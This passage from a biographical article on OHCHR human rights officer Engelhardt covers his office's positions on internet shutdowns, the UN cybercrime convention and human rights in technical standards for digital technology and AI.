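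No source connects Engelhardt with the June report, Türk's speech or the resolution.

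## His other subjects: internet shutdowns, cybercrime and AI policy bodies

Besides privacy and AI, Engelhardt has worked on internet shutdowns and technical standards, and his ITU biography also lists cybercrime. He has said little in public about these subjects, so most of what is known is his office's position.

### The 2022 report on internet shutdowns

On 23 June 2022, nine months after the AI briefing, Engelhardt helped launch an OHCHR report on internet shutdowns at a press conference in Geneva. He again appeared with Peggy Hicks, and UN Geneva's *Internet Shutdowns Report 23 June 2022* (2022) lists a third speaker, Marcelo Daher, another human rights officer. The Human Rights Council had requested the report in resolution 47/16, and OHCHR received 80 submissions for it.

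OHCHR's *Internet shutdowns* (2022) defines a shutdown as any measure by which a government, or someone acting for it, deliberately disrupts online communication for a large number of people. The crudest method is to order telecom companies to cut every connection in a country, region or neighbourhood. Some governments cut only mobile data, which has almost the same effect where few people can afford broadband.

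Others slow the network or force phones back to 2G, a mobile technology from the 1990s. Phones still show a connection, but at 100 kilobits per second a 20-megabyte video takes about 27 minutes to send, and live broadcasts from a protest become impossible. A government can also block a single service, such as a messaging app. This often requires deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines traffic and blocks the app's data. People can sometimes get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides where their traffic is going, so some governments block those too.

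OHCHR assesses shutdowns mainly under article 19 of the Covenant, on free expression. The government has to prove that a shutdown meets the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. A court or another independent body should approve the shutdown beforehand, and the government should announce its legal basis, area and duration in advance. People should be able to challenge it in court even after service returns.

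Campaigners recorded 38 internet shutdowns during school exams between 2016 and 2021, almost all of them nationwide. Even if preventing cheating is a legitimate aim, schools can collect phones at the door, so there is clearly no need to disconnect a whole country.

OHCHR said that blanket shutdowns can never be justified, but that blocking a particular service might be, as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances. Several Special Rapporteurs have gone further and rejected shutdowns altogether. The difference matters little in practice, since OHCHR found that governments almost always exceed the legal limits.

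### Official reasons and actual effects

The report's figures come from #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 244 organisations, which recorded 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021. Governments cited national security for 150 of them and the need to stop hate speech, disinformation or other harmful content for 132. The official reason was unknown in 228 cases, across 55 countries. OHCHR printed a figure of 189 for shutdowns justified by public safety, but Hicks said 199 at the press conference, and news reports repeated her number. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake.

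The coalition campaigns against shutdowns, but it corroborates cases before recording them. Governments often deny or hide shutdowns, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high. OHCHR's argument that shutdowns fail to make people safer has less support. OHCHR noted that violence rose after many shutdowns, but governments tend to order them when they already expect trouble, so the violence might have risen anyway.

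Engelhardt's one published remark from the press conference is about hospitals that could not reach their doctors in emergencies. He said "they installed loudspeakers on the hospitals to call them". UN Geneva published the remark in an edited 91-second video that does not include the country or the date. OHCHR's report mentions hospitals in the same situation, but not the loudspeakers.

The example shows why shutdowns usually fail the proportionality test, since the hospital patients had nothing to do with whatever the government was trying to stop. Ordinary phone calls were apparently not getting through either, or the hospitals could have rung their doctors. OHCHR noted that governments sometimes cut the telephone network along with the internet.

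At least 27 of the 46 least developed countries had imposed internet shutdowns since 2016, and many of the same countries were receiving aid to expand internet access. OHCHR wanted development agencies to seek commitments from governments to limit shutdowns. It said telecom companies should use every lawful means to resist a shutdown order and, if they lose, apply it as narrowly as possible.

Shutdowns have since become more frequent. Access Now, the digital rights group that coordinates #KeepItOn, counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024, compared with an average of about 155 a year in the period OHCHR studied. Better detection may explain part of the increase. In autumn 2025 the Taliban cut internet and mobile phone service across almost all of Afghanistan for about two days.

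### The UN cybercrime convention

OHCHR commented throughout the negotiations on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia initiated in 2019, but no known source connects Engelhardt with any of OHCHR's submissions.

OHCHR accepted that cybercrime harms people's rights and that common rules could help investigators obtain evidence from abroad, and it did not oppose a cybercrime treaty. But it was concerned that some governments already used cybercrime laws against their critics, and that a broad treaty would oblige other countries to help those governments.

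In its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024), OHCHR asked for a short list of offences, mostly ones that cannot exist without computers, such as breaking into a system or destroying data. It accepted a few others, such as computer fraud. It also wanted the hacking offences to require dishonest or criminal intent. Without that condition, a researcher who enters a hospital's network uninvited to find and report a security flaw could be guilty of illegal access.

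The draft also required states to give their police powers that applied to almost any crime that leaves a digital trail. OHCHR wanted police to use these powers only for the convention's own offences, with a factual basis for suspicion and prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. It asked negotiators to delete the articles on intercepting messages and on real-time collection of traffic data, which shows who contacts whom and when. It also opposed a clause on compelling people who know a computer system to help the authorities search it. The clause could force an employee to hand over encryption keys or reveal software flaws that criminals might then exploit.

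OHCHR softened its position on cross-border cooperation during the talks. Its first choice was always to limit cooperation to the convention's own offences. OHCHR's *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2023) proposed, as a fallback, adding only crimes that cause death or serious bodily harm. The office argued against a threshold based on prison sentence length because sentences vary so much between countries. By July 2024 it would accept a four-year threshold, provided that it applied in both countries and that the crime involved bodily harm, coercion or clearly defined financial wrongdoing.

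Negotiators agreed on a text in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it that December. It met only some of OHCHR's requests.

| What OHCHR wanted | What the adopted convention contains |
|---|---|
| A short list of offences | A fairly short list, without terrorism or extremism, but article 4 still extends to crimes under other UN treaties |
| Criminal intent as a condition for hacking offences | An option that each state may choose |
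| A clause against using the convention to suppress human rights | Article 6(2), which contains such a clause |
| Strong safeguards on police powers | A duty of proportionality, but no general requirement of prior independent approval |
| No articles on interception, real-time traffic data or compelled assistance | All three |
| Narrow sharing of electronic evidence | Sharing for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
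| A duty to refuse requests that could lead to human rights violations | Grounds on which states may refuse, but no such general duty |

Suppose a country punishes insults to its king with five years in prison and asks another country for a blogger's emails. The offence is serious enough for the convention's rules on sharing evidence to apply. The insult is not a crime in the second country, so that country may refuse, but it may also choose to help. OHCHR's proposal would have required it to refuse.

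Evidence of a murder or kidnapping may now be on a server abroad, which is a reasonable argument for broad cooperation. But OHCHR's fallback would have covered both crimes, so this argument does not justify including every offence with a four-year sentence.

Some governments thought the safeguards went too far. Iran forced a vote on article 6(2) and lost. Russia shared Iran's objections to the clause and complained that the treaty left out terrorism and extremism, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024). Norway supported the treaty but regretted that it lacked some human rights safeguards. States plan to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes, which could bring back the broad offences that OHCHR opposed.

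Seventy-two states, not including the United States, signed the convention at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Other states can sign until 31 December 2026, but a signature alone does not bind a state. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

### Why human rights staff work on technical standards

Engelhardt's most recent known work is on technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different companies work together or that describe how to test them. Most are voluntary, but OHCHR (2023) noted that companies often cannot compete without following them. Governments sometimes make them compulsory or accept compliance as evidence that a product is lawful. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

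Engineers can therefore settle questions about people's rights before any court or parliament considers them. For example, if a standard for testing face recognition requires only average accuracy, a product can pass even though it often misidentifies women with dark skin. Separate results for each group would expose the problem, but someone on the committee has to ask for them. The Global Network Initiative complained in *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* that AI standards often replace "human rights" with vaguer words such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust".

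Legal principles are difficult to turn into technical specifications. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's core standards. In its minutes of a discussion after an OHCHR talk in November 2023, one participant described a continuing "tussle" between privacy and the need to identify users (IETF, 2023). For example, whether a system stores a full name or a pseudonym affects what the police can later obtain. Human rights law provides tests for such a choice, but they don't specify which data field an engineer should use.

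### His appearances at AI and standards bodies

The OECD lists Engelhardt as a former participant in ONE AI, its network of AI experts, but does not say when he took part or in which working group.

He moderated a panel in a webinar series for the ITU. ITU's *The Interplay Between Human Rights and Technology* lists the other participants, including a Czech diplomat, a manager from Meta and Mallory Knodel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US campaign group. The webinar was on 8 December 2023, according to eTrade for all's *The Interplay Between Human Rights and Technology* (2023). Neither page includes any remarks by him.

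AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists Engelhardt on a panel on human rights and AI on 16 March 2026, at the British initiative's summit in Glasgow. The other speakers came from standards work, consulting and AI ethics. The panel was to discuss whether existing laws and standards protect people well enough from advanced AI. The hub published a summary of the topic but not of what each speaker said. OHCHR was also a partner of the summit in both 2025 and 2026, but AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists Türk and Hicks, not Engelhardt.

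That summary confuses two documents from Seoul. It dates the "Seoul statement" to an AI summit in May 2024, where governments adopted a separate Seoul Declaration. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that the three main international standards bodies, including the ITU, issued the Seoul Statement on 2 December 2025. One of its four commitments is to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). That commitment does not require any change to a standard.

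The Glasgow programme, from almost a year after the April 2025 event in Geneva, still lists Engelhardt as a human rights officer. Four months later, he was scheduled to speak at an IETF meeting in Vienna for 20 minutes on 20 July, about ways of bringing human rights into standards for digital technology. The agenda from IETF (2026) misspells his name. Knodel, who was on his 2023 panel, co-chaired the group.

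The slides for that session, OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), are the fullest known material under his name, though they present the office's work. They list several obstacles: standards bodies have little human rights expertise, human rights specialists know little about standards, English dominates the discussions, and poorer countries and small companies seldom take part. OHCHR's proposed remedies include human rights training, money for people who cannot afford to attend, and a way to flag drafts that raise human rights concerns.

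The most concrete proposal is a set of guidelines under discussion at the ITU. They contain 15 screening questions, with checks before work on a standard begins, when a draft is available and before adoption. A standard would also include a paragraph on its human rights implications. According to one slide, human rights improve standard-setting without slowing it down. The slides include no data to support this, and checks at three stages must take some time, although finding a problem early may save more. The slides end with a request for feedback, including on children's rights and AI agents, followed by Engelhardt's name and UN email address.
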